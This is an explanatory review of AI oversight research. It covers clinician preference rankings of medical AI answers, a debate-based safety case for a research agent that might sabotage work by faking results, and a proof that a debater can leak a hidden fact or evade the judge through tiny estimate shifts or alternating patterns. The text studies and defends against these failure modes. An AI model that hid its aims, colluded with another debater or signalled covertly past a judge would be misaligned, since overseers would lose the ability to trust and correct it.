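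Asking experts which response they prefer can't replace an absolute check, because a highly ranked model can still fail often. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two AI models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2, with negative scores for clinically significant failures. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the third-ranked model, DeepSeek-Chat, failed in 5.0%. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so these rates aren't a fair test of which model is safer.

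On questions about heart tracings, 89.9% of the answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. If the failures in each pair were independent, about 81% of pairs would contain no acceptable answer. The models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Elhassan and colleagues suggest reversing a clinician's preference when the rejected answer had the higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. That makes the ranking more sensitive to safety, but an answer scoring −1 would still beat one scoring −2. Reporting failure rates directly, which they also recommend, deals with this problem better.

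### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. Their sketch has four main claims.

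1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by any change of strategy, however large.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Debate training continues while the company uses the agent, and this keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

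The claim that equilibrium leads to correct answers depends on the training signal. Judges' random mistakes should average out, but systematic mistakes, such as those from a shared bias, must be rare. The debate must also reach roughly the answer judges would reach if they considered every possible argument, and small errors during the debate must not change that answer.

Buhl and colleagues don't give numbers for the error rates. The rate a company can tolerate depends on how many bad actions it would take to do serious damage. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and ε is 1%, it will take 10 bad actions on average. This may be acceptable if sabotage requires 50 bad actions, but not if it requires one. The argument applies only to low-stakes settings, where the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared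 with everything at stake. The dam is not a low-stakes setting, because one decision could flood the valley.

Most of the debates in this plan would be about an absolute question, such as whether an answer is true, so one side is always right, but that side may miss the flaw that would prove its case. Another suggested question is whether something is "the right next action for answering this research question". An action could fit that description and still be dangerous, so the company would also have to ask whether it is safe.

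If the debaters miss the same flaws, each of the four claims becomes harder to defend. Their rewards may stop rising, which looks like equilibrium even if a better strategy exists. Missed flaws also limit how low the error rate ε′ can go. If 3% of answers have a flaw that neither debater notices, and the judge accepts those answers, ε′ is at least 3%.

Further training won't correct a flaw that no debate exposes, and may reward the agent for repeating it. These flaws could be more common with new kinds of research questions, so the error rate could rise without anyone noticing.

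Shared mistakes may also come in clusters. An average of 10 bad actions per run could mean 10 in every run, or 1,000 in one run out of 100 and none in the others. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent is dangerous only in the second case, although its error rate is the same in both. Holding several debates on each finished paper doesn't help if the same flaw goes unnoticed in all of them.

Buhl and colleagues accept that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. They also warn that a paper could mislead readers without containing a false claim, and that debates about whether its claims are true might not reveal this.

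### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) shows that a debater can pursue a hidden aim while the judge still reaches the correct verdict. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly proves that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge is right about the bridge but also forms a view about who is to blame, which the other debater had no reason to contest.

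The proof concerns the doubly-efficient debate game. At each step of a long computation, Alice estimates the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0, and the game then draws a 1 with that probability. Bob can challenge an estimate, but the judge has to allow small errors because nobody knows the exact probability. Alice can use this allowance to reveal a hidden fact by raising all her estimates slightly if it is true and lowering them slightly if it is false.

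Suppose she shifts each estimate by Δ. Her chance of winning hardly changes if Δ is below 1/(16d). Here d is at least 150, and it is larger when the final answer is more sensitive to small errors. Over T steps, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T before levelling off.

With d = 150, Δ must be below 1/2,400, and Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until about 5.8 million steps. The theorem is therefore most relevant to very long computations. In a debate of a few pages, selective evidence, as in the bridge example, is probably a greater danger, but it is much harder to measure. Holland and colleagues did not test AI models, and they measured how much a reader could learn about the hidden fact, not whether the reader would be misled.

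A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Honest errors tend to cancel out in the average, which makes a constant shift easier to detect. If Alice's claim is correct and she estimates honestly, she still wins at least 60% of the time. If she shifts every estimate by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins less than 1% of the time.

Catching shifts smaller than 1/(16d) requires W to be above 256. The judge then has to check all of those steps instead of one, which takes more than 500 times as many samples. Alice might also avoid detection by alternating upward and downward shifts in a pattern her intended reader knows, since the shifts would cancel out in the average. The judge also checks only if Bob asks, and he may not ask if he shares Alice's hidden aim and cares about it more than winning.
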